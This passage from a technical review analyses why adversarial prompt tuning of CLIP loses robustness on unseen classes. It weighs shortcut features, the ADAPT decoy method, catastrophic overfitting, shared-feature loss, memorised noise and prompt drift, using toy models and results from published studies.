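$$\text{base: } (1.5-\varepsilon)+(3-\varepsilon)s,\qquad \text{new: } (1.5-\varepsilon)-(3+\varepsilon)s$$

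At ε = 1, each increase in s raises the base margin by twice that amount and lowers the new margin by four times that amount. Tests on held-out images of the base classes would show only improvement.

In this model, robust accuracy falls long before clean accuracy does. When s reaches 1/8, the classifier gets half of the new points wrong under attack but 99.7% right without one. Clean accuracy drops to 50% only when s reaches 1/2. APT's final scores don't match the earlier stage, when mostly robust accuracy has fallen, because its clean and robust accuracy on new classes fell by similar proportions. Nor do they match the end of the process, when both would be near zero.

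### How a decoy removes the shortcut

ADAPT trains a decoy prompt to pick up the shortcut and a target prompt that must differ from the decoy. In the two-feature problem, an ℓ1 penalty moves the decoy's weight onto the shortcut. If the absolute weights can sum to at most 1, the score at the positive base centre is 3 with all the weight on the shortcut and 1.5 with all of it on the semantic feature. Any mixture scores in between, so the decoy becomes d = (0, 1).

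The target must be perpendicular to the decoy:

$$w\cdot d=w_{\text{sem}}\times 0+w_{\text{sho}}\times 1=w_{\text{sho}}=0$$

That leaves only the semantic weight, which must be positive to fit the base data, because a negative weight would reverse every answer. The target is therefore w = (1, 0), up to scale. With these weights, the positive centre scores 1.5 in both the base and the new classes, so it stays correctly classified under any perturbation budget below 1.5.

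In the model, giving up the shortcut lowers robust accuracy on base classes from nearly 100% to 89.4% at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues found no such drop in CLIP, where average robust accuracy on base classes was 27.48% with ADAPT and 27.40% with APT. The model's drop is only 0.6 points at ε = 0.5, but such small budgets don't correspond to CLIP's situation, since attacks defeat most base images there. ADAPT may have replaced the shortcut with other robust features, which is impossible with only two dimensions, or APT may have relied on the shortcut less than the model suggests.

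### The shortcut's larger margin

Chen and colleagues placed the base classes 6 units apart along the shortcut and 3 along the semantic axis, and this choice decides the outcome. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studied linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which correlate with the core features. When the attacker had a separate limit for each feature, adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features only if their scale was larger than that of the core features.

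Swapping the two distances shows the same thing. With the positive base centre at (3, 1.5), the best weights are proportional to (3 − ε, 1.5 − ε), so the shortcut's weight reaches zero first as the budget ε grows. Without adversarial training, the weights (3, 1.5) would give 95.3% robust accuracy on the new classes at ε = 1. Training against that attack would give weights of (2, 0.5) and raise that accuracy to almost 100%. Nobody has measured which of these cases CLIP's features resemble.

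The result also depends on the shape of the attack. If the attacker instead had to keep the total length of the change below ε, the best weights would stay at (1.5, 3) for every budget, as Dobriban and colleagues showed for classes of equal size. Adversarial training would then not increase reliance on the shortcut. In CLIP, the limits apply to pixels, and there is no reason to expect them to limit the embedding's movement equally along a semantic and a shortcut direction.

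Even with the original distances, ordinary training leads to (1.5, 3), which gets almost every new point wrong, so the failure does not need adversarial training. Because this shortcut is present in every clean point, the example fits CoOp's loss of accuracy on new classes better than it fits the claim that the model learns attack patterns.

If the shortcut has exceptions, attacks can change which feature training favours. Suppose the shortcut has the wrong sign for 10% of the base points. A classifier that uses only the shortcut then gets 90% right, while one that uses only the semantic feature gets 99.99% right, so ordinary training would favour the semantic classifier. Under attack at ε = 1.5, the shortcut classifier still gets 90%, but the semantic classifier drops to 50%. Adversarial training would therefore favour the shortcut classifier, even though it fails on new classes.

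The strength of the correlation also matters in Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, which analyses a very similar two-feature model. They trained one linear classifier on clean points, used it to perturb those points, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed points. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature matched the label half the time. The perturbations lowered accuracy when the spurious feature was easier to separate and strongly correlated with the label. Perturbations limited per coordinate could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to separate. Ordinary adversarial training gave matching results. All the experiments used synthetic data.

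### Reversed and uninformative shortcuts

The most drastic assumption is that the shortcut changes sign for every new point. A feature that helps classify beagles and pugs might instead carry no information about cats. The table below gives the accuracy of the weights (1.5, 3) on new classes under different assumptions, with ε = 0.5. The semantic classifier gets 99.99% clean and 99.4% robust accuracy in every row.

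| Shortcut coordinate in the new classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed for every point | 0% | 0% |
| Centred on zero for both classes | 95.3% | 50% |
| Around 3 or −3 at random | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed for 30% of points, as in training for the rest | 70% | 70% |

If the shortcut coordinate is centred on zero, the positive class still scores 2.25, so clean accuracy barely falls. Robustness falls more, because the attacker can still move the shortcut coordinate, which has a large weight. The margin reaches zero at an attack budget of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the semantic classifier. If the coordinate varies at random between 3 and −3, the shortcut overrides the semantic feature and accuracy falls to chance, but most correct answers stay correct under attack.

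The last row comes closest to APT, which lost about 30% of both clean and robust accuracy on new classes. This match only weakly supports a shortcut, because the 30% was chosen to fit. Any process that makes about 30% of previously correct answers wrong, with or without an attack, would give the same result.

On real data, a complete reversal should push accuracy below chance, which happens on only one of the 11 datasets, EuroSAT. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear projection on the texture dataset DTD to extract the part of each image embedding that is most useful for the base classes. With a hand-crafted prompt, this part alone gave 22.45% clean accuracy on the new classes. That is lower than the 30.56% from the rest of the embedding, but guessing would give less than 5%, so this part was not reversed on the new classes.

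### Known axes

The decoy works because the shortcut lies exactly along one of the coordinate axes. An ℓ1 penalty favours solutions that use few coordinates, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, each would mix the two features equally. The base classes would lie farthest apart along the mixture (1, 1), and the penalty would make that the decoy. The target would then have to be (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the base data would select (−1, 1), which scores 1.5 at the positive base centre. It scores −4.5 at the positive new centre, so the remedy would itself cause the failure.

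Without any penalty, the decoy would learn (1.5, 3) from clean base data. The two targets perpendicular to it, (2, −1) and (−2, 1), would both score zero at the base centres, and the base data provide no basis for choosing between them. At the positive new centre, however, one scores 6 and the other −6.

The full method pushes the decoy's text embeddings away from those of the hand-crafted prompt instead of putting an ℓ1 penalty on the decoy. In the two-feature problem, this could also lead the decoy to the shortcut, provided the hand-crafted prompt lay exactly on the semantic axis. With two dimensions, the perpendicular condition then fixes the target up to sign. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions in these experiments, so being perpendicular to one decoy leaves 511 dimensions open, which may contain other shortcuts.

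The "new classes" in the two-feature model are also just the old classes with their points moved. The labels are still bird and non-bird, and the same weights w apply to old and new classes. In CLIP, each new name gets new weights, so the two-feature model cannot represent the simpler explanation that training does not control the embeddings of unfamiliar names. Chen and colleagues call the division into semantic and shortcut parts an "analytical abstraction", not an exact description of CLIP's features. Their example shows that a shortcut can raise robustness on base classes and lower it on new ones, but not that this happens in CLIP.

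## Experiments inside trained networks

Shortcuts are harder to find in a trained network than to build into a two-feature problem, because nobody knows in advance which of the network's features are shortcuts. Researchers have looked for them by removing weights, comparing how a network scores different classes, and splitting CLIP's image embeddings into parts.

### Shortcuts in the early layers

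In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used "pseudo-robust shortcut" for a feature that defends against single-step attacks but not against PGD attacks on the same classes. Chen and colleagues, who do not cite that paper, call a feature pseudo-robust if it works on base classes but fails on new ones. Evidence for the first kind of feature is therefore not evidence for the second.

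The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. If the loss curves sharply within the budget, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts where the loss is high, so FGSM misses perturbations that PGD finds. A network trained only on FGSM images can therefore lower its training loss by curving the loss surface around each image, without becoming robust.

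Lin and colleagues observed this in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 using a single-step attack with a random start and a budget of 16/255. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. When the network was most robust, the noise barely changed the loss, especially in the early layers. As robustness began to fall, the early layers became sensitive first, and after the collapse they were by far the most sensitive.

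They also computed the singular values of the convolution kernels, which are the amounts by which each kernel, written as a matrix, stretches its input in different directions. The values were fairly even before the collapse. Afterwards some were much larger, and in the early layers the large ones had nearly tripled. A small change to the image can then grow as it passes through the network. This is consistent with the sharper loss surface, but it doesn't identify any feature that the network relies on.

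The removal tests come closer to that. Lin and colleagues took the collapsed network and removed weights from its first five layers:

- Removing more and more weights at random lowered accuracy under FGSM from 26% to 6% and raised accuracy under PGD slightly.
- Removing small weights had almost no effect on either.
- Removing only the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%.

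Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. They concluded that the shortcuts are in certain large weights of the early layers, and that the network's dependence on these shortcuts causes catastrophic overfitting.

A robust accuracy of 2.65% is very low, since a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would get 10% on CIFAR-10, with or without an attack. This also suggests a more mundane explanation of the rise. A network that has lost important weights may respond less to the image, and that alone would push its accuracy under PGD up from near zero towards 10%, while its accuracy under FGSM fell. Removing the same weights from a network that had not collapsed would be a useful control. Removing weights from the late layers is not an ideal control, because those layers are much wider in this kind of network and can probably lose more weights without harm.

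The collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, was only 26% before Lin and colleagues removed anything, although they write that the shortcuts alone can "impeccably defend" against such attacks.

### Perturbing the weights during training

If the network depends on a stable link between certain weights and the attack, disturbing those weights during training should prevent the collapse. Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, perturbs the weights w by an amount ν as well as the image by δ, and chooses both to raise the loss:

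$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i,\,\nu}\ L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,w+\nu)$$

The size of the weight perturbation, relative to the weights, falls from the first layer to the last. For layer l of N it is

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(N+1)}\Big)^{\gamma}\right)$$

The experiments used γ = 0.3. With 17 layers, this gives the first layer the full β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 16% and the last 0.6%. LAP computes both perturbations from the same backward pass, so an epoch took 11.8 seconds instead of 11.0. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps took 59.1 seconds.

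The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after the last epoch.

| Budget | Single-step training | Single-step training with LAP | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 42.88% | 43.14% | 46.37% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 26.04% | 33.13% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 15.69% | 21.98% |
| 32/255 | 0% | 8.04% | 10.88% |

LAP prevents the collapse, so it is far more effective than removing weights afterwards. At a budget of 32/255, however, neither method helps much, since always giving the same answer would be about as accurate. It is less clear whether LAP works by blocking shortcuts in the early layers. An older method that perturbs the weights and then removes the perturbation left robust accuracy at zero. When Lin and colleagues changed that method to keep the perturbations, without concentrating them on the early layers, it reached 12.53% at a budget of 16/255. LAP with perturbations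 in random directions reached 11.22%. Perturbing only the first layer did not work.

The persistence of the perturbations seems to matter most for preventing the collapse. Concentrating them on the early layers mainly protected clean accuracy, which was 64.83% with LAP and 30.00% with the modified older method. These results fit both the shortcut explanation and the simpler view that anything that keeps the loss surface smooth prevents catastrophic overfitting.

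### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues studied ordinary robust overfitting, and they divided features by the number of classes that use them. Their method starts from the last layer of a network. If g(x) is the vector of features that the network computes for an image and W holds the weights of the last layer, the score for class i is the sum of g(x)ⱼWᵢⱼ over all features j. The separate terms of that sum form the attribution vector:

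$$A_i(x)=\big(g(x)_1W_{i1},\ \dots,\ g(x)_nW_{in}\big)$$

For each class they attacked its test images, computed the attribution vectors for the correct class and averaged them. The class correlation matrix C contains the cosine between the average vectors of every two classes, and the class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up its positive entries outside the diagonal:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},\,0)$$

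If a network's attributions to wheels, a car's roof and a truck's cargo bed are (2, 2, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 2) for trucks, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5. If the network comes to rely less on wheels and the vectors become (0.5, 3, 0) and (0.5, 0, 3), the cosine drops to 0.03. With ten classes there are 90 entries outside the diagonal, so CAS cannot exceed 90.

Wei and colleagues measured CAS and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three training budgets:

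| Stage of training | CAS, robust accuracy at 8/255 | At 12/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7, 36.9% | 15.6, 29.8% | 14.4, 23.8% |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6, 47.8% | 18.9, 38.7% | 17.5, 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0, 42.5% | 8.7, 34.1% | 8.4, 28.1% |

The network thus uses more shared features until robustness peaks and fewer after that. They saw the same drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a different limit on the attack, and in a transformer. With an attack budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, CAS barely changed between the best and last checkpoints. Maps of the image regions behind a decision showed a similar pattern in some cases. For one car, the best checkpoint used most of the vehicle, including a wheel, while the last used only the roof and misclassified the image under attack. They acknowledge that many images are harder to interpret.

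They attribute the drop to hard labels, which train the network to give all the probability to one class. A wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as "car". Early in training, relying on wheels still lowers the loss because they help rule out birds and frogs. Once the loss is low, the remaining error comes largely from similar classes, and the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have.

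A lower CAS does not always come with lower robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the network had a much lower CAS in the last epoch than in epoch 10 but was more robust. Networks trained on clean images also use fewer shared features throughout, by the same kind of measure, and generalise well to clean test images. A low CAS is therefore not enough to make a network generalise badly, and the table does not show that losing shared features causes the loss of robustness. The closest experiment to an intervention is training with another network's soft labels, which kept CAS almost level and reduced robust overfitting. But soft labels give similar classes some of the probability, so they should raise CAS whether or not CAS affects robustness.

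CAS also fell during catastrophic overfitting, reaching 2.1 as robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of overfitting involve the loss of shared features. The drop in CAS could equally be a by-product, since a network whose robust accuracy has collapsed would produce very different features for attacked images anyway.

### Why the loss discourages shared features

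Wei and colleagues also prove a result about a small synthetic problem. It has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and each pair of classes has one feature in common, with weight w₂. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, under the worst perturbation within ε, plus a penalty λ on the squared weights. The weights that minimise it are

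$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}\big)}{\lambda}$$

The extra term σ/√π arises because each wrong class shares one feature with the correct class. The loss depends on whichever wrong class scores higher, and the larger of two independent draws exceeds the mean by σ/√π on average. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shared features lose all their weight at a budget of about 0.36, while each class's own feature keeps some weight until the budget reaches 0.5.

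Yet shared features would still help. At a budget of 0.4, the correct class outscores a given wrong class under attack 65.5% of the time if the model uses only the classes' own features, and 71.4% of the time if it weights both kinds equally. Wei and colleagues prove that this probability rises with w₂ until w₂ equals w₁. (Their proof uses twice the variance that the model implies, which alters such percentages but not the conclusion.)

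The model has no training set or epochs, only a best solution for each budget. It explains why the loss would discourage useful features, but not why a network first learns them and later loses them at the same budget.

This could matter for unseen classes. If a network uses wheels to recognise cars and trucks, some of what it has learned also applies to buses, even if it has never seen one. The shape of a car's roof is less likely to transfer. Adversarial prompt tuning uses the same hard labels, so it may also favour features specific to individual base classes. But Wei and colleagues tested only the classes in the training set, and in the Caltech101 curves robustness did not deteriorate on the training classes.

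One could compute the same measure for CLIP by multiplying each entry of the image embedding by the corresponding entry of the text embedding. One would first have to subtract the average text embedding, since a component shared by all classes raises CAS without changing any prediction. Chen and colleagues did not make this measurement.

### What a prompt can change

The networks in both of these studies changed their own weights during training. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's image encoder frozen, so the distortion that Lin and colleagues found in early layers cannot develop there. If tuning moves the text embedding of class c by Δ^c, the difference in score between classes y and c changes by

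$$z(x)\cdot(\Delta^{y}-\Delta^{c})$$

The prompt can only reweight features already present in z(x), so any shortcut it relies on must come from CLIP's original training or from the adversarial training that made the encoder robust. The cross-class results carry over to prompt tuning somewhat better than the early-layer results, because they concern how a classifier weights its features. But in the networks of Wei and colleagues, the features were changing too.

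### Splitting CLIP's image embeddings

The linear projection that Chen and colleagues trained on DTD was their attempt to find shortcuts in CLIP's image embeddings. They learned it by adversarial training on the base classes, with both encoders fixed. It is a matrix P with 512 rows and columns, which splits each image embedding z into a learned part and a residual:

$$z_U=zP,\qquad z_S=z-z_U$$

They then classified each part with the same hand-crafted prompt. The first row of the table gives the results for the whole embedding in their main test, at a budget of 4/255. They do not state the budget for the split embeddings, so comparing those results with the first row assumes the same budget.

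| Part of the embedding | Base classes: clean / robust | New classes: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, z | 32.87% / 16.09% | 34.30% / 18.48% |
| Learned part, z_U | 37.27% / 15.74% | 22.45% / 10.65% |
| Residual, z_S | 19.93% / 9.78% | 30.56% / 14.98% |

The learned part does better than the residual on base classes but worse on new ones. Chen and colleagues take this as support for dividing CLIP's features into a shortcut part and a more transferable part.

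Training chose P to help the base classes, so the learned part should beat the remainder on those classes by design. Its weakness on new classes is a real finding, but we would expect that from ordinary overfitting too. P has 262,144 entries, and if the test used the standard 16 images per class, the training set had fewer than 400 images. A matrix with so many entries and so little training data can damage the embeddings of other classes even if it has learned no shortcut.

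The robust accuracies are harder to reconcile with the claim. A pseudo-robust feature should defend well on the base classes. But if the budgets match, the learned part is slightly less robust there than the untouched embedding, even though adversarial training produced it, and far below the 25.35% that an APT prompt reaches on the same classes. Its robustness is not unusually fragile on new classes either. Of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 42% correctly under attack on base classes and 47% on new ones. Its accuracy on new classes is lower in general, not just under attack.

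Removing the learned part lowers robust accuracy on new classes from 18.48% to 14.98%, so that part contained something useful. If it were a shortcut that misleads the classifier on new classes, removing it should have raised accuracy there. The result also conflicts with the mathematical analysis that the test is meant to support, which assumes that the hand-crafted text embeddings have no component in the shortcut directions. Under that assumption, if z_U were pure shortcut, the hand-crafted prompt would give every class a score of zero and could only guess.

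The residual also has a technical problem, because it depends on the scale of P, which the training loss cannot determine. CLIP compares directions, so scaling P up or down does not change how the learned part classifies an image. If P were half the identity matrix, both parts would be z/2 and would give identical answers. If P were twice the identity, the learned part would classify exactly as before, but the residual would be −z and would choose the class that fits worst. Chen and colleagues mention no constraint that fixes the scale or makes the two parts perpendicular.

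The test's main limitation is that it uses only the hand-crafted prompt. It might show that some directions in the embedding serve base classes better than new ones, but it cannot show that adversarial prompt tuning (APT) makes a prompt rely on those directions. Testing that would require classifying both parts with an APT prompt, preferably at several points during training, to see whether the prompt relies increasingly on the learned part. A second matrix trained on clean images would show whether the attacks contribute to the effect.

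### The plot of the decoy prompts

The other evidence from inside CLIP is Chen and colleagues' t-SNE plot of the text embeddings for Caltech101 after training with ADAPT. t-SNE maps high-dimensional points onto a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. The target prompt's embeddings lie around those of the hand-crafted prompt for both base and new classes, while the decoy prompts' embeddings lie elsewhere in separate groups. The decoys classify base classes well and new classes much worse, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that each decoy has converged on different shortcuts.

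ADAPT's losses pull the target prompt towards the hand-crafted embeddings and push the decoys away from them, so the t-SNE plot confirms that the optimisation worked but doesn't show what the decoys learned. The decoys' separation from each other is a little more interesting, because nothing in the losses pushes them apart. But each decoy starts from its own initial vectors and trains only when the algorithm selects it, and that alone could make two prompts end up in different places. Distances between separate groups in a t-SNE plot also mean little, because the method mainly preserves neighbourhoods.

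The decoys' poor accuracy on new classes is also easy to explain. Training rewards them for moving away from the ordinary meaning of the class names and does nothing to offset the effect on new classes. APT's results had already shown that a prompt can do well on base classes and badly on new ones. The plot would be better evidence about APT's failure if it included an APT prompt and showed it moving towards the decoys during training.

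### Memorised noise

One explanation for robust overfitting that does not need shortcuts of this kind is that the network memorises noise in images it cannot otherwise learn. Lee and Chung (2026) arrived at this in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. In adversarial distillation, a student network is trained on attacked images to match the probabilities given by a robust teacher network. Lee and Chung asked why a more robust teacher can make the student less robust.

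The experiment compared 60 networks of each design, trained with six methods and ten random seeds, at their most robust epochs. All 60 ResNet-18 networks got the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images wrong, about a tenth of the set. The number was 1,559 for a much larger design, so the images are too hard for a network of a certain size to learn robustly, rather than simply mislabelled or unreadable.

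Lee and Chung then analysed a two-layer network that cannot represent the feature identifying these hard images. The network first learns the feature that works for all the other images. Once their losses are small, those images contribute little to the gradient, but the hard images still contribute, and the network can fit them only by memorising the random noise in each one. An attacker can exploit this memorised noise on new images to outweigh the useful feature. Robust test error approaches zero when the training set has no hard images, but ends up at about one half or more with even a few.

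They also tested this on real images by replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. The gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing grew with the share of unlearnable images. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation over time, because they changed the suspected cause directly. A student model whose teacher was uncertain about the hard images stayed stable even at 20%.

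Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points when the teacher's predictions on the hard images were confident, and by 0.53 points when they were not. The two teachers were different published models, so they differed in more than confidence.

This account explains why soft labels reduce robust overfitting, since hard labels are as confident as a teacher can be. The cross-class account also explains it. Measuring CAS in a network trained only on learnable images would help to choose between the two accounts. If CAS still fell while robustness held steady, the loss of shared features would look like a side effect.

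Memorised noise does not easily explain robust overfitting in CLIP prompts, because it should reduce robustness on fresh images of the training classes, and on Caltech101 it doesn't. It might still contribute indirectly, since training images that the frozen encoder cannot separate under attack would keep producing gradients late in training, and those gradients change the prompt vectors that new class names also use.

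### Noisy labels and a mismatched loss

Wei and colleagues cite label noise as a further explanation. An attacked image keeps its original label, even if the perturbation has made it look partly like something else. A hard label then overstates how certain the answer is, and a network that fits the label exactly learns that error. If so, soft labels should also help, and larger perturbation budgets should do more harm. As with memorised noise, the damage should appear on the training classes first.

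The loss may also be at fault. Adversarial training uses cross-entropy both to train the model and to choose the perturbation, but the attacker aims to cause an error, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause one. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.54. The first has the higher cross-entropy (1.08 versus 0.80), so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks it, even though the model still classifies it correctly and would misclassify the second.

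In a non-zero-sum formulation of adversarial training, the attacker and defender have different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The synthetic problem of Wei and colleagues contains a related mismatch on the defender's side, because the weights that minimise the defender's loss do not give the highest robust accuracy. For CLIP, however, the mismatch exists from the first epoch and also affects base classes, so some further mechanism would be needed to make robustness decline only on new classes.

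### Drift from pretrained knowledge

In CLIP, the embeddings of new class names may drift because nothing in training controls them. This simpler account is the strongest alternative to the shortcut explanation, and the training curves did not rule it out. The hand-crafted prompt works on new classes because CLIP was originally trained on many similar sentences, and tuning can move the prompt away from them. Drift would also explain why CoOp lost accuracy on new classes even without attacks.

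Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Their method includes a loss term that keeps the target prompt's embeddings close to the hand-crafted ones, and removing it did more harm than removing any other component. They suggest that without it the model may suffer "catastrophic forgetting" of its pretrained knowledge. That phrase usually refers to a network whose weights have changed, but here the weights are intact, and putting the hand-crafted prompt back immediately restores the original performance. The knowledge is still in the network, and the tuned prompt is worse at eliciting it.

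Drift and shortcuts could both contribute, and the size of the movement can be used to tell them apart. In 512 dimensions, the inner product between a vector of length 0.5 and an image embedding of length one is typically about 0.02 if the vector's direction is random, but 0.5 if it points along the embedding. Random drift therefore has to be large to reverse many decisions, while a small movement is enough if it consistently follows a direction that misleads the classifier.

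One could check this without training anything new. The test would shift the hand-crafted embedding of each new class name by a random vector as long as the shift that APT produces, then measure robust accuracy again. CLIP's embeddings do not fill the space evenly, so the random vectors should follow the spread of real text embeddings. If accuracy fell as far as it does with APT, drift alone could explain the failure. If it fell much less, the prompt would have to be moving the embeddings in a specifically harmful direction, though that direction might be unrelated to attack patterns.

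## Decoy prompts and orthogonality, tested by controlled experiment

Chen and colleagues gave ADAPT one loss term that limits drift from the hand-crafted prompt and another intended to prevent shortcuts. Training without each term in turn therefore gives some evidence about the two explanations, which the training curves could not distinguish.

### One training step

ADAPT trains a target prompt and a pool of K decoy prompts. Each prompt has 16 trainable vectors. Each iteration begins as in APT, with a PGD attack on a batch of images against the target prompt's text embeddings t_t for the C base classes.

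The algorithm then picks one decoy at random and computes its text embeddings t_d. If t_H stands for the embeddings of the hand-crafted prompt (the semantic anchor), the decoy's loss is

$$L_{\text{decoy}}=L(x+\delta,\,t_d,\,y)+\alpha\cos(t_d,\,t_H)$$

The first term is low when the decoy classifies the attacked images correctly, and the second falls as the decoy's embeddings become less aligned with the anchor. One gradient step updates the randomly chosen decoy to lower the sum of the two terms, while the other decoys stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues expect the random selection to lead different decoys to learn different shortcuts.

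Last, the target prompt takes a step to lower its own loss:

$$L_{\text{target}}=L(x+\delta,\,t_t,\,y)+\beta\,\|t_t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2\!\big(\bar t_t,\ \mathrm{sg}(\bar t_d)\big),\qquad \bar t=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}t^{c}$$

The middle term, the semantic loss, pulls the target's embeddings towards the anchor. The last term, the orthogonal loss, averages each prompt's embeddings over all base classes and reaches zero when the target's average is perpendicular to the decoy's. After training, Chen and colleagues use only the target prompt.

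The stop-gradient operator sg treats the decoy's average as a constant, so the orthogonal loss updates only the target, not the decoy. In the algorithm as printed, sg does not change the result, because the step differentiates only with respect to the target's vectors, and the decoy's embeddings do not depend on those.

The main experiments use K = 2, α = 0.01, β = 30 and λ = 0.05. The decoys have a learning rate of 0.01, five times the target's, so that they learn shortcuts quickly.

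With these weights, two of the extra terms are small. Turning a decoy from the anchor's direction to the opposite direction lowers its loss by 0.02, and the orthogonal loss adds at most 0.05. By comparison, a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. The small terms can still matter where cross-entropy barely changes, for instance when all class embeddings move together.

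The weight of the semantic loss is harder to judge. The printed formula sums the differences over all 512 entries of an embedding. If an embedding moved by a length of 0.1, spread evenly over the entries, the sum would be 2.3 and the penalty 68, large enough to keep the prompt from changing much. But ADAPT raises clean accuracy on base classes by more than 15 points over the hand-crafted prompt, so the code probably averages over the entries, which would make the penalty 0.13.

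The decoy's loss and the orthogonal loss also conflict beyond a certain point. The decoy's loss is lowest when the decoy points directly away from the anchor. A target close to the anchor would then have a squared cosine of nearly 1 with the decoy, so the orthogonal loss would push the target away from the anchor. The two losses are compatible only if the decoy ends up roughly at a right angle to the anchor. Chen and colleagues do not report the angles.

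The decoys train on images attacked against the target prompt, never against the decoys themselves. PGD uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label, and a decoy could learn to use it. The target has much less chance to do this because every attack is newly computed against its current version. So "learning the attack's patterns" may describe the decoys better than it describes an APT prompt.

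### Computing cost

The decoys add almost no time to classification. ADAPT takes 1.72 milliseconds to classify an ImageNet picture and APT takes 1.70. They add more to training. ADAPT needs 9.65 hours and 27,470 MB of memory to train on ImageNet's base classes, while APT needs 5.83 hours and 11,454 MB.

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra memory to the pool of decoys in one place and to the active decoy's computation graph in another. The graph must be the main cause, since the pool contains only two sets of 8,192 numbers. Updating a decoy requires storing the text encoder's intermediate results for every class. On the texture dataset DTD, which has far fewer classes, ADAPT needs only 17% more memory and 32% more time than APT. With a larger CLIP model on the same dataset, these increases fall to 8% and 16%, because the attacks on the image encoder take up more of the total.

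### Where the parts come from

The phrase "learning what not to learn" goes back to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, who trained networks on data with a known bias. Their objective adds the mutual information between the network's features f(X) and the bias b(X) to the usual classification loss:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(y,\,g(f(x))\big)\big]+\lambda\, I\big(b(X);f(X)\big)$$

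Mutual information measures how much information the features contain about the bias. Nobody can compute it directly for such a network, so Kim and colleagues trained a second network to predict the bias from the features. They reversed the sign of the gradient that flows from this second network back to the feature extractor, which trained the extractor to make the prediction fail.

In one experiment, the training pictures showed only bright dogs and dark cats. An ordinary network then classified 75.0% of dark dogs and bright cats correctly, while Kim and colleagues' network classified 90.3% correctly. The gain was smaller on faces. When the training set contained young women and older men, accuracy at identifying the sex of older women and young men rose from 59.9% to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suspect that this gain was smaller because age and gender are not fully independent, so removing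 information about one also removes information about the other. They conclude that a bias must be well understood before it is removed.

ADAPT has no labels for shortcuts, so it has to treat anything a decoy finds that classifies attacked base images and lies away from the anchor as a shortcut, which could include features worth keeping. *Learning from Failure* (2020) is closer to this design because it trains one classifier to rely on an unintended cue and uses it to train a second that avoids the cue. It distinguishes training images that agree with the cue from those that conflict with it, but ADAPT has no conflicting images if a shortcut holds on all the base classes.

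The orthogonality penalty also has a precedent. Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, trained on labelled images of one kind and unlabelled images of another, such as plain digits and digits on busy backgrounds. They split each image's features into a shared part and a part private to its own kind, and penalised the overlap:

$$L_{\text{difference}}=\big\|H_{\text{shared}}^{\top}H_{\text{private}}\big\|_F^2$$

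Each row of the two matrices holds one image's features, and the loss contains one such term for each kind of image. The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared entries of the product, so the penalty is zero only if every shared feature has a zero inner product, across the images, with every private feature. A private part made of useless noise could also meet that condition, so Bousmalis and colleagues required the two parts together to reconstruct the image. ADAPT uses the decoy's cross-entropy for the same purpose.

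Accuracy on the digits with busy backgrounds rose from 77.4% with an earlier method to 83.2%, and on synthetic and real traffic signs from 92.9% to 93.1%. The reconstruction and the penalty were added together, so these comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) objects that such a constraint may be too weak to remove redundancy and separate the parts.

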